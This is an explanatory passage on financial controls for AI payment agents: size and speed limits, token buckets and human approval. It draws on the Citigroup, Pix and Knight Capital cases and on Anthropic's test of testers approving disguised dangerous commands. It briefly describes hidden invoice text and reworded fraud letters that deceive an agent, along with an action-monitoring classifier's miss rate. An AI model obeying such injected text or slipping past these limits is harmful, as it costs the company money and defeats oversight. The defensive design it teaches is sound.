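The company can compare the result with the cost of a check. If the supervisor costs $60 an hour and takes three minutes, each check costs $3. When the expected loss is well below that, checking every item costs more than it saves, especially since the supervisor will miss some errors.

The company should estimate the agent's error rate by testing it on the company's own past work. If the agent processes 1,000 old invoices and gets five wrong, the estimate is 0.5%. An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 trials could still have a true error rate of 1%, since an agent with that rate would get through 300 trials without an error about 5% of the time. The company has to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

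Here are three tasks at the pump company, with invented figures:

| Task | Amount | Error rate | Share lost for good | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a small software subscription with the current supplier | $40 | 2% | 50% | $0.40 |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order and a receipt, to a supplier on the list | $4,000 | 0.5% | 10% | $2 |
| Change a supplier's bank details and pay its invoice | $18,400 | 1% | 100% | $184 |

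The agent can renew the subscription alone, using a single-use card. Even a much worse error rate would cost less than having someone look.

The decision is closer for the matched invoice. An overpaid supplier that wants more orders will usually refund the difference, so the company would recover most of the money. But five errors in 1,000 is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be 1%, which would put the expected loss at $4. The company might let the agent pay matched invoices of up to $2,500 alone, since the expected loss on each would be at most $2.50 even at the higher rate, and send larger ones to the supervisor. If it had used DualEntry's figure of one task in six, the expected loss on a $4,000 invoice would have been about $67, and the company would not let the agent pay anything alone. This difference is a good reason to measure the error rate on the actual task. The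 estimate assumes that mistakes are independent, but a corrupted supplier file could make every payment in a batch wrong, so the company also needs a daily limit on total payments.

For changing bank details, the $184 is probably far too low, because the 1% comes from testing the agent on ordinary letters. A fraudster writes a letter to deceive the agent and can keep rewording it until it works. For a task that an outsider can profit from, the company should assume that an attack will eventually succeed and consider the whole possible loss, here $18,400 plus every later invoice from the same supplier. The agent can draft the change, but a person should confirm it by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. Many companies have a similar rule for people. In a survey that PYMNTS reported, 57% of finance chiefs said they required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing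 payments.

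## Setting size limits that cannot be overridden

The pump company has decided to let its agent pay matched invoices of up to $2,500 on its own. As with any spending cap, the company has to enforce that limit somewhere the agent can't change it.

A hard block is a limit that the user can't override, while a soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss. If the agent submits a payment of $2,600, a hard block at $2,500 stops it, but a soft block only produces a message. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, doesn't count a limit as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also shouldn't be able to avoid the limit by splitting an order into smaller ones.

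A soft block works only if the user stops to think. ESMA suggests requiring traders to take an active step before dismissing one, such as retyping the order's details. This gives a person a second chance to notice an extra zero, but retyping takes an agent no effort, and it would probably repeat its mistake. An agent can read hundreds of warnings in seconds, but its response depends on how it interprets them, and hidden text on an invoice could lead it to treat such warnings as routine. When an agent triggers a soft block, a person should decide whether to release the payment.

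### Item, batch or account

The simplest limit applies to a single payment, but it misses errors that are individually small. Suppose the agent prepares 50 delivery charges averaging $20, or $1,000 in all, but misplaces the decimal point in each by two places. The payments now average $2,000, below the $2,500 limit, and total $100,000. A hard limit of $50,000 per batch would stop them. But the agent could send the same payments in three smaller batches, so the company also needs an account limit that covers everything the agent has sent or queued.

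Any of these limits can be absolute or relative. An absolute limit, such as $2,500, is easy to test and needs no other data. But it is very loose for small suppliers, and would allow a $2,400 charge for the $40 software subscription. A relative limit compares the payment with the purchase order or with what the company normally pays. Blocking anything above five times a supplier's average would catch even a single $2,000 delivery charge.

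A relative limit can't be based on payment history for a new supplier, which has none, and a limit based on recent payments rises with them. A supplier that raised its invoice by 20% every month would never look unusual compared with the month before, but after a year it would be charging nearly nine times as much. An absolute limit would cap that increase. Relative limits also depend on data that may be missing on the day, and missing data contributed to an error at Citigroup.

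### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer set out to sell $58 million of European shares. A client's order had left the firm exposed to a fall in world share prices, and the sale would hedge part of that risk. Two UK regulators later fined the firm over the trading that followed. The fullest accounts are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety.

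The trader was selling a basket (many companies' shares in one instruction) based on a share index. The order system had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

To confirm the size, the trader looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the system had used a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader, expecting 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

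At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks had produced 65 of the warnings and soft blocks the rest. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without scrolling down. One of the soft blocks applied to any basket above $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" was the firm's term for the total value of a basket.)

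A final confirmation box then showed what remained after the hard blocks, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK.

The orders went to an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. The algorithm started at 8:56:40 and had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries by 9:10:30, when the trader cancelled the orders. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million on the trades, and the two fines came to about £61.6 million.

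### Reconciling the figures

Some accounts of the case say that the firm's controls blocked $248 billion and let $196 billion through, while others say that they blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. All four figures are correct, but they describe different points in the chain.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
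| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |

The $255 billion in the FCA's press release (2024) includes the seven refused orders as well as the 58 cancelled ones. The trading system refused those seven because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so it might well have accepted them on an ordinary Monday. The lower figure, which excludes them, is therefore the better measure of the size limits. The limits stopped 56% of the basket by value, but only one order in six.

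Four other controls suspended orders once selling had begun. One stopped trading in a stock whose price had moved 15% since the order arrived. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it in the two years since. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more orders.

The algorithm's slow schedule, which sold about $100 million of shares a minute, probably limited the damage as much as any of these controls did. If the trader had chosen to sell everything at once, the time to cancel would have been far shorter.

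### Two teams that were watching

The firm had staff to catch this kind of error. In the first six seconds, the trading system issued 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order was above $25 million. The team that normally handled such alerts was on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed this work over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders.

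That desk didn't pass on any of the 284 alerts. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find the cause. It didn't learn that its own firm was the cause until after the trader had cancelled.

A second team watched for disorderly trading across the firm, but a filter on its system removed 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team saw the remaining eight and emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

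The trader found the error partly by luck, after opening a risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown a long position of just over $1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was still growing. The trader went back to the order system, saw the mistake and cancelled the orders after several attempts, about 15 minutes after entering them.

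The firm lost an average of about $3.5 million per minute of selling. At that rate, it might have lost around $7 million even if somebody had acted on the first alerts within two minutes. A loss of that size is a good reason to stop such an order before it leaves the firm.

### The limit New York had

In London, Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order in the basket.

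The claim that a hard block would have prevented the accident rests mostly on arithmetic, since $444 billion is 111 times the New York limit. The $100 million soft block triggered that morning even though it lacked the market data to calculate the basket's value, so a hard block built the same way would have cancelled the basket. A block that allowed any basket it couldn't price would have been useless. Similarly, a missing purchase order, price or payment history should stop an agent from paying an invoice.

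A limit relative to trading volume would also have worked. The firm had a hard block on any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders sent straight to an exchange, not to those sent through the selling algorithm. According to the FCA, the block would have stopped every order in the basket if it had covered both routes.

The main limit London had was $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The trader had meant to sell an average of about $166,000 of each, so the limit was about 12,000 times the normal size. The mistaken orders averaged $1.3 billion, which was still below the limit, so a limit that loose mostly catches orders for the largest companies in an index.

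Within two weeks the firm had cut the limit for each stock to $250 million, added a $4 billion block on baskets and extended the 95% block to the algorithm's orders. These changes would prevent a repeat of the same error, but a $3 billion basket, more than 50 times the size the trader intended, would still be below the new basket limit. The firm presumably trades real baskets of that size, and it has to rely on other checks to catch errors too small to reach the limit.

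This is one case, and a person made the typing error. An AI agent could easily make the same one, since it also has to enter a number in the right box. The hard blocks would work the same way whoever filled in the form.

### What trading rules require before an order leaves

US and EU rules both require trading firms to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The US rule is the 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applied in the Knight Capital case. It requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders that look wrong in price or size, and apparent duplicates. The EU equivalent is Article 15 of the technical standards known as RTS 6. Most of these checks have a close equivalent for an agent that pays invoices.

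| Check on an order | Required by | Equivalent for an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | Both | Block any payment above a fixed amount |
| Maximum quantity | Both | Block an invoice for more units than the warehouse received |
| Price within a set range | Both | Block a unit price more than, say, 5% away from the purchase order |
| Duplicate order | 15c3-5 | Block a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number |
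| Total credit, capital or risk limit | Both | Block a payment that takes the agent's total, including pending payments, over its limit |
| Permission to trade the product | Both | Block payees and types of purchase the company hasn't approved |

Article 15 also limits how many messages a firm sends and how often a strategy repeats, which are limits on speed more than size.

The company needs several of these checks because each misses errors that another catches. When the SEC (2010) adopted the US rule, it gave the example of an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so a limit on value would not catch the error. If the pump company's agent records 400 seals at $46 as 46 seals at $400, the total is still $18,400, and only a check on price or quantity will catch the mistake.

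The SEC also requires brokers to count orders when they enter them, not when the trades take place. Suppose the agent has a total limit of $10,000 and submits five payments of $4,000 within a minute. If the system counts only payments that have settled, the total is still zero at each check, and all $20,000 goes out. If it counts payments on submission, it allows two and blocks the other three. Brokers may count an order at less than its full value if they have good evidence that many of their orders never lead to a trade. An invoice payment nearly always goes through, so the company should count the full amount.

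Large orders raise a similar problem. The algorithm at Citigroup split each order into small ones, so a limit applied only to the pieces would not have detected anything unusual. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the original order, to each piece and to the running total of the pieces. For the pump company, the original order is the invoice. If an agent is instructed to pay everything on time and a $6,000 payment is rejected as over its limit, it might try three payments of $2,000. The system should therefore compare the limit with the total of all payments against the same invoice.

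### Where to put the block

The safest place for a limit is the last point that every payment has to pass through. At Citigroup, the 95% block was on one route to the exchange and the order went through another. A company has the same weakness if its accounting system enforces the $2,500 limit but the agent can also pay by card or upload a payment file to the bank.

The bank is usually that last point, but it can't compare a payment with the purchase order or the delivery record, so the company has to check price, quantity and duplicates in its own systems. It can ask the bank to enforce the limits on payments, batches and totals.

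If no single control covers every payment route, the company can divide the limit among the routes. The SEC describes a broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges by allowing $200,000 at each. If the customer uses less than that at one exchange, the broker can't raise the limit at another. Similarly, an agent with a total limit of $10,000 could have $7,000 for bank transfers and $3,000 for card payments, with no transfer of unused allowance between the two.

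Removing a check that looks redundant can accidentally disable another one. In January 2021, Citigroup's London firm asked its technicians to switch off some checks in the program that sent orders to exchanges, because an earlier system already made them. A software bug switched off the duplicate-order check as well. Nobody noticed until May, when the program began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single client's trade. It had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

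A firm that uses someone else's block still needs to choose the limit itself. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms that let an exchange set their limits or use a vendor's controls without understanding them. A bank's default daily limit has the same drawback, since the bank may have chosen it for a much larger customer.

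### When a genuine payment is too large

A hard block also stops payments that the company wants to make. Some firms that commented on the SEC's proposal worried about this, particularly that a duplicate check would reject orders that merely looked alike. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers account for each customer's usual trading.

Another incident at Citigroup's London firm shows how a justified block can lead to a loss. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares from a competitor. The firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each was above its €20 million limit for a single order. The staff dealing with the rejection could see only the purchase, not that it was paired with a sale. They split the purchase in two and placed an order for 2 million shares before the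 market closed, with no sale to balance it. This pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. A person who releases a blocked payment needs to see what else depends on it.

The number of such cases depends on where the company sets the limit. The pump company needs a second hard block above the agent's $2,500, because its supervisor can approve larger invoices and could miss a mistake, as Citigroup's trader did at the final confirmation. Suppose the company makes 200 payments a month and 1% of them are above $25,000. A block at that level would stop $184,000 typed in place of $18,400, but it would also stop about two genuine payments a month. If each takes two people 20 minutes to handle, that adds up to 80 minutes of staff time a month. A block at $5,000 might stop 30 genuine payments a month, and staff would soon release them out of habit.

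Setting the limit just above the largest payment of the past year would be a mistake. If that payment was a $96,000 insurance premium, the company would be allowing a $95,000 error every day to avoid one exception a year.

Article 15 lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it. The pump company could handle its insurance premium in much the same way:

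1. The system blocks the payment. The agent can attach the invoice and explain why it is due, but it has no access to the limit.
2. The financial controller, who doesn't run the agent, checks the premium against the policy and confirms the bank details with the insurer.
3. The finance director authorises $96,000 to that insurer, for that invoice, until the end of the day.
4. The system makes the payment and the exception expires. The $25,000 limit stays in force for everything else.

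Temporary limit increases should expire automatically. FINRA found firms that raised limits during the day without approval, or didn't ensure that temporary increases were reversed. Citigroup set its 15% threshold in response to unusual conditions and kept it for two years after they ended.

Permanent changes need a different process, since raising a limit affects every later payment. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders at Citigroup's London firm changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders didn't know they needed approval. A limit that its users can edit is in effect a soft block, so the login that changes the limits should belong to someone who neither runs the agent nor approves its payments.

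ESMA expects firms to record how often each limit triggers and to use those records when reviewing the limit. If a block stops genuine invoices from the same supplier every month, the company should probably give that supplier its own higher limit. A block that has never triggered may be set well or may be as loose as London's $2 billion limit. Comparing it with the largest ordinary payment will usually show which.

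## Setting limits on speed and total volume

A hard block at $2,500 doesn't stop an agent from sending a hundred payments of $2,400. To prevent that, the pump company needs a velocity limit. A velocity limit only has to count payments or add up their value, while fraud scoring has to rate how suspicious each payment looks. The main difficulty is deciding when old payments drop out of the count and whose payments to include.

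### When old payments drop out of the count

The simplest method is a fixed window. The program adds up payments from midnight to midnight and then starts again from zero. But with a limit of $100,000 a day, a faulty agent can pay out $200,000 in three minutes without exceeding its limit on either day, by sending $100,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $100,000 at 12:01 a.m.

Moving the reset to a better hour can help. Máximo reported for Agência Brasil that in 2021, after a rise in robberies and short kidnappings linked to instant payments, Brazil's central bank capped transfers between individuals at R$1,000 from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The bank applied the cap to an account's total for the whole period, so a robber could not get a second allowance by holding a victim past midnight. Choosing the hour is less useful against software, which can run at any reset time.

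A sliding window removes the reset. Before each payment, the program adds up what the agent has paid in the previous 24 hours and blocks the payment if it would bring the total above $100,000. The program has to store the time and amount of every payment, which is easy to do. But the agent can still spend the whole $100,000 in one minute, and then it can't pay anything for a day.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills at a steady rate. It starts full, each payment takes out its own value, and the program refuses any payment larger than what is left. If B is the full allowance and r is the refill rate, the most the agent can spend in any period of length t is:

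B + r·t

The agent starts the period with at most B, and the refill adds at most r·t. It often adds less, because a full bucket stops refilling. With a bucket of $50,000 that refills at $10,000 an hour, the agent can spend at most $50,000 + 8 × $10,000, or $130,000, in eight hours.

| Limit | Most in five minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most per day in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, $100,000 a day | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
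| Sliding window, $100,000 in 24 hours | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Bucket of $50,000, refilling at $10,000 an hour | about $51,000 | $290,000 | $240,000 |
| Bucket of $50,000, refilling at $2,000 an hour | about $50,000 | $98,000 | $48,000 |

The bucket is by far the strictest limit over five minutes, but a generous refill makes it the loosest over a day. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, a full bucket with a $10,000 hourly refill could release up to $670,000. The company can avoid this by stopping the refill outside working hours, which would cap the weekend total at $50,000.

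Setting B and r separately is useful because reacting faster reduces only the losses that accrue at rate r. An agent can empty the bucket in seconds, so B is lost before anyone reacts. After that, the money leaves at rate r. If the supervisor needs 30 minutes to stop the agent, the exposure is at most $55,000, and another hour's delay adds $10,000. The unprotected agent in the earlier example lost $2.4 million, also in 30 minutes. B must be at least as large as the biggest payment the agent should make, or that payment will never go through.

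### Whose payments go into the count

Suppose a company runs forty agents, each with a limit of $10,000 a day. If a corrupted supplier file reaches all of them, they can spend $400,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. Forty clerks could in theory do the same, but hiring that many takes months. Someone with the right login can start forty more agents in a minute, each with its own $10,000 limit.

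*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly separate counts can fail. The researchers examined the payment pages of 389 popular websites and used their own cards to test whether someone could guess a card's missing security details by spreading the attempts over many sites.

All but six of the sites open to this kind of guessing limited the number of attempts, most of them to between six and ten. But each site counted only the attempts made on that site. The team made more than 11,000 guesses at the security codes of its Visa cards without meeting any central limit, and found the right code for every card. Mastercard's network counted attempts centrally and detected the guessing after fewer than ten, even when they came through different websites.

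The websites' limits were the same for both networks, so the central count very probably caused the difference. Results from 47 sites where the card's own bank checked the shopper's identity support this explanation. The guessing didn't work there because the bank could see every request for the card. The study is nearly ten years old, so it doesn't show how Visa's network behaves now.

One participant can do little alone to stop a thief. Ali and colleagues warned 36 of the sites, and four weeks later eight had changed something. One, for example, had previously allowed unlimited attempts and now allowed 100 per card in 24 hours. That limit protects the site's own page, but a thief can use another site. A company is in a similar position when its accounting software, card issuer and bank each keep their own count of an agent's spending.

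The company can count payments at four levels and make every payment pass all of them. The limits here are invented.

| Counted per | Daily limit | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $10,000 | One faulty agent | The same fault in forty agents |
| Owner (the person or department that runs the agents) | $40,000 | An owner who starts more agents to get more allowance | A fault that several departments share |
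| Payee | $20,000 | Many agents deceived into paying one account | A theft spread over many accounts |
| Firm | $100,000 | Any larger loss, whatever the cause | Anything smaller |

The company-wide limit can be far below the $400,000 that the agents' individual limits add up to, because the forty agents rarely all have their busiest day at once. If they normally spend $60,000 in total, a company-wide limit of $100,000 is ample. Dividing that $100,000 equally would give each agent only $2,500 and needlessly stop an agent with an $8,000 job.

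With only a shared limit, one faulty agent can use up the whole allowance and halt the other thirty-nine. The agent limit reduces this risk by capping each agent at a tenth of the firm's total.

The program also has to check the count and deduct the payment in a single step. If ten agents send requests at the same moment when $10,000 is left, and the program deducts each payment only after responding, it will approve all ten against the same $10,000. Simultaneous requests are rare with clerks but may happen every day with agents.

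### Brazil's thefts of 2025

C&M Software connects Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment network. Early on 30 June 2025, thieves used C&M's systems to take money that its customers held at the central bank for settling payments. Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025) reconstructs the theft from police statements and press reports. The thieves had paid a junior developer at C&M roughly $3,000 to hand over his login and enter commands that gave them remote access. Apura thinks they then obtained the keys that C&M's customers used to sign payments, so the orders they sent looked genuine.

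BMP Money Plus had the largest known loss of any customer. Between 2:03 and 7:04 a.m., R$541 million (about $97 million) left its account in 166 transfers. A clerk could have made transfers at that pace by hand, one every 109 seconds, so a limit on the number of payments would almost certainly not have stopped them. But the average transfer was R$3.3 million, so a limit on value could have stopped them early.

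A BMP executive learned of the theft at 4 a.m., when someone at another bank called about a transfer of R$18 million. The transfers went on for another three hours. If the thieves kept a steady pace, they took about R$330 million of the R$541 million after the call.

Estimates of the total vary widely, partly because some victims never came forward. A year later, Bahia Notícias' *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis* put the money diverted through C&M at about R$813 million. A second theft of similar size had already taken place on 29 August 2025, when thieves sent about R$710 million through another provider, Sinqia, according to its parent company's filing, quoted in CISO2CISO (2025). American Banker's *Brazilian heist highlights real-time payment fraud concerns* reports that they used stolen but valid credentials and that the main victims were HSBC and a firm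 called Artta.

A week later the central bank capped each transfer at R$15,000 ($2,775) for payment firms it had not yet authorised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025). The cap also covered institutions that connect through an outside provider, as Banco Central do Brasil's *Informe STR 020/2025* (2025) explains for TED, an older type of bank transfer.

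The cap is loose for most customers. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual 2025* reports that the average Pix transfer between institutions in December 2025 was R$443, and that 99% were below R$3,900. The cap restricts businesses more, because payments from one business to another made up under 4% of transfers but half of the value, which works out to about R$5,700 each.

The cap limits the size of each transfer but not the total. At the pace the thieves used at BMP, it would have held the loss below R$2.5 million. To take the full R$541 million in transfers under R$15,000, they would have needed more than 36,000 transfers, or two a second for five hours. A script could do that, and Pix handles more than a million transfers even in its quietest hour. But if the thieves had used the same 108 recipients, each would have received over 330 transfers, and somebody might have noticed that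 sooner.

Limits per recipient would also have helped. About half of the money stolen from BMP went to a single payment firm, Soffy, in 69 transfers. With a limit of R$1 million per recipient, the thieves could have taken no more than R$108 million unless they found more accounts.

### Did the cap work?

There is some evidence that it did, but it's thin. Bahia Notícias put the total diverted in 2025 at about R$1.5 billion. The C&M and Sinqia thefts account for nearly all of that, and both came before the cap. The thefts reported afterwards were much smaller. Thieves took about R$26 million from a client of the payment firm FictorPay, and about $18 million from reserves that the bank BTG Pactual held at the central bank, according to The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack* (2026).

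The cap doesn't explain the smaller loss at FictorPay, because it didn't cover the route the thieves used, whether or not they were looking for a way around it. The money went through Celcoin, which had its own direct connection to Pix, according to Particle News' *Vendor breach linked to FictorPay hits Brazil fintechs*.

Attacks did not become rarer either. Banco Central do Brasil's *RIG 2025* counts 39 serious cyber incidents involving fraud in 2025, up from nine in 2024. About 65% of that year's serious incidents of all kinds came in the second half, though the report doesn't separate incidents before the cap from those after it. The central bank also introduced other measures, such as requiring institutions to reject transfers to accounts they had good reason to suspect of fraud. Two enormous thefts are too few to establish a trend, so the cap may have prevented a third, or there may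 not have been a third anyway.

In March 2026 the central bank added a limit that does apply to the total. Banco Central do Brasil's *BCB Resolution No. 554* (2026) lets an institution set a minimum balance for the account it uses to settle instant payments, and the system rejects any order that would take the balance below that minimum. If the institution has switched on automatic blocking, the account then stays blocked until someone unblocks it by hand.

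An institution with R$600 million in the account and a floor of R$550 million can therefore lose at most R$50 million overnight, however many transfers the thieves make. The floor is useful at night because institutions can top up these accounts only on working days, until about 7 p.m., so they have to leave enough money in them to cover the night or weekend, when the fewest people are watching. The floor works like a token bucket with no refill until morning. It protects only institutions that choose to use it, and only if the thieves don't also have the login that changes it.

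### Throttles in trading

Trading firms limit speed in two ways, and Article 15 of the EU's RTS 6 requires both. A message throttle caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends to an exchange in a given period. A repeated execution throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of runs, the system shuts off automatically until a designated person turns it back on.

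A cap on repeats would have reduced Knight Capital's losses. Its router made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. If the router had stopped after 1,000 trades per order, it would have made at most 212,000 trades instead of 4 million. At the same average loss per trade, Knight would have lost about $24 million instead of $460 million. A better cap would have been the size of the customer's order.

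In 2021, a Citigroup program sent about 600 orders a second for a single client's trade. A cap of 1,000 orders per trade would have stopped it in under two seconds. Throttles would have helped much less with the firm's $444 billion error in 2022, because the orders went out at a normal pace and only their value was wrong.

Article 15 doesn't give numbers for these limits. It requires firms to base their market and credit risk limits on their capital, strategy and risk tolerance, as well as how long they have traded with algorithms and how much they rely on outside vendors. Firms must also adjust those limits as prices and liquidity change. To set a message throttle for each strategy, a firm can start from the busiest legitimate seconds in its own records of that strategy and add a margin.

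Legitimate traffic peaks when prices are moving fast, which is also when a firm may urgently need to cancel old orders. A throttle that also blocks cancellations can leave the firm with trades it no longer wants, so it makes sense to reserve part of the allowance for cancellations. For the same reason, the pump company's agent should still be able to cancel or recall a payment after it has used up its limit.

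The company could also copy the repeated execution throttle by having the agent stop after every 50 payments until the supervisor restarts it. An unnoticed fault then couldn't continue all weekend. But an agent that pays 600 invoices a day would need 12 restarts a day, and within days the supervisor would probably be restarting it without checking the payments.

### Choosing a limit for uneven work

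An agent's workload can be high and very uneven. Suppose the pump company's agent pays seven invoices on an ordinary day, worth $8,400, and 66 on the last working day of the month, worth $79,200. A clerk's limit of $15,000 a day would spread the month-end payments over six days and pay some suppliers late. A limit of $80,000 would allow all the month-end payments in one day, but on an ordinary day it would let a thief take nearly ten times what the agent spends.

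A company can keep the limit on invoice payments low by spreading them out, because it knows the due dates and can pay early. A bucket of $25,000 that refills at $3,000 an hour during an eight-hour working day allows up to $97,000 in payments over three days. If the agent starts two days early, that just covers the month-end invoices and two ordinary days' work, which total $96,000. A thief could take at most $25,000 at once, or $49,000 over the first day. An agent that trades or buys goods to meet customers' orders can't spread out its work this way, so its limit has to allow for real peaks.

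Nobody can raise a fixed limit by manipulating data, but the limit has to be high enough for the busiest hour, which makes it loose in all the others. In 2025, Pix handled an average of 13.3 million transfers between 6 and 7 p.m. and 1.1 million between 4 and 5 a.m. A fixed limit suited to the evening would be about twelve times too high for the early-morning hour when BMP found out about the theft.

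A relative limit can follow the agent's normal spending pattern by allowing, for example, three times what it usually spends at that hour or on that day of the month. As with size limits, a limit based on recent spending rises if spending gradually increases. The total of approved invoices due that week is a better basis for the limit, provided the agent can't approve invoices or change their due dates.

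An earned limit starts low and rises as the agent builds up a record. A new agent might begin at $500 a day and double its limit after each month without a known error, up to $10,000. But the agent could reach its maximum long before anyone found its first bad payment, since the median employee fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months. A clean record with honest invoices is also weak evidence of how the agent will treat a fraudulent one, and a thief can wait for the limit to rise. The record should also stop counting when the company changes the model behind the agent.

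Brazil's central bank offers a way to earn a higher limit that depends less on waiting. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Forum Pix* (2025), an institution that connects through an outside provider can be exempted from the R$15,000 cap if the central bank has accredited the provider and an independent auditor has confirmed certain safeguards. For example, the institution must not share its signing keys with the provider, and it must check transactions before signing them. This is a better test than a clean record because it addresses the weakness the thieves seem to have exploited at C&M.

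The pump company could combine all three limits by giving each new agent an earned limit, holding the agent's daily spending to a multiple of the invoices due, and setting a fixed ceiling for the whole firm. The ceiling should be an amount the company can afford to lose, because it has to hold when the other two limits are wrong.

### What survives machine speed

A cap on total value still works at machine speed because a program can enforce it as fast as an agent can spend. The cap has to cover every agent and every way of spending, or the agents' separate allowances will add up to far more than the company meant to risk.

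The limit no longer gives people time to notice a problem, as the pump company's runaway script showed. A slow refill restores some of that time, but only for the money still in the account after the bucket has emptied.

A cap on the number of payments is only partly effective. It stops a runaway program like Knight's, but it would not have stopped the 166 very large transfers at BMP.

A token bucket also lets a faulty agent that has emptied it start paying again as soon as the refill allows. With a refill of $10,000 an hour, the agent can lose $10,000 an hour indefinitely. A daily limit has the same drawback to a lesser degree. An agent that reaches its limit should therefore stop until a person has found out why.

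## Choosing what a person approves

Maker-checker requires a person to approve every payment, whereas the limits on size and speed involve a person only when an agent reaches one of them. An AI agent can almost immediately submit more payments than a company's checkers can review.

A checker who spends two minutes on each item, one minute less than the pump company's supervisor, can read 240 items in an eight-hour day. An agent that makes 20 payments a minute makes 9,600 in the same time. A company that kept the agent busy all day would need 40 checkers to read every payment. A single checker would have three seconds for each one.

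The checker would probably start approving payments by the page, and the records would still show that a second person had approved all 9,600.

### What 1,053 testers let through

Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from programming. Anthropic built Claude Code, an agent that writes software, to ask the user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people handle those requests.

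Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each action, which blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused six that the classifier allowed. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

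Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of an agent's single requests but reject 39% of its plans for a whole job. They also start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off, which avoids the requests altogether.

The testers were writing code in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy their own data, so a payables supervisor has more reason to be careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, because it published the figures while announcing that the classifier would replace the requests. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work, and called it no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

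Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The gap between requests and plans doesn't show that people judge plans more accurately. Most single commands are safe, so approving nearly all of them is correct, and a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else.

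Even so, the 13.6% is low enough to change the arithmetic of a check. When the pump company graded its agent's tasks, it compared the expected loss on each item with the $3 cost of having the supervisor look. That is generous to the supervisor, who can only save money on the errors they notice:

saving per check = expected loss × chance that the checker notices

A matched $4,000 invoice had an expected loss of $2. If the supervisor noticed errors as rarely as the testers did, checking that invoice would save 27 cents on average. A $3 check would pay for itself only on items with an expected loss above $22. A change to a supplier's bank details, with an expected loss of $184 or more, would still be well worth checking.

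### Two payments that people did check

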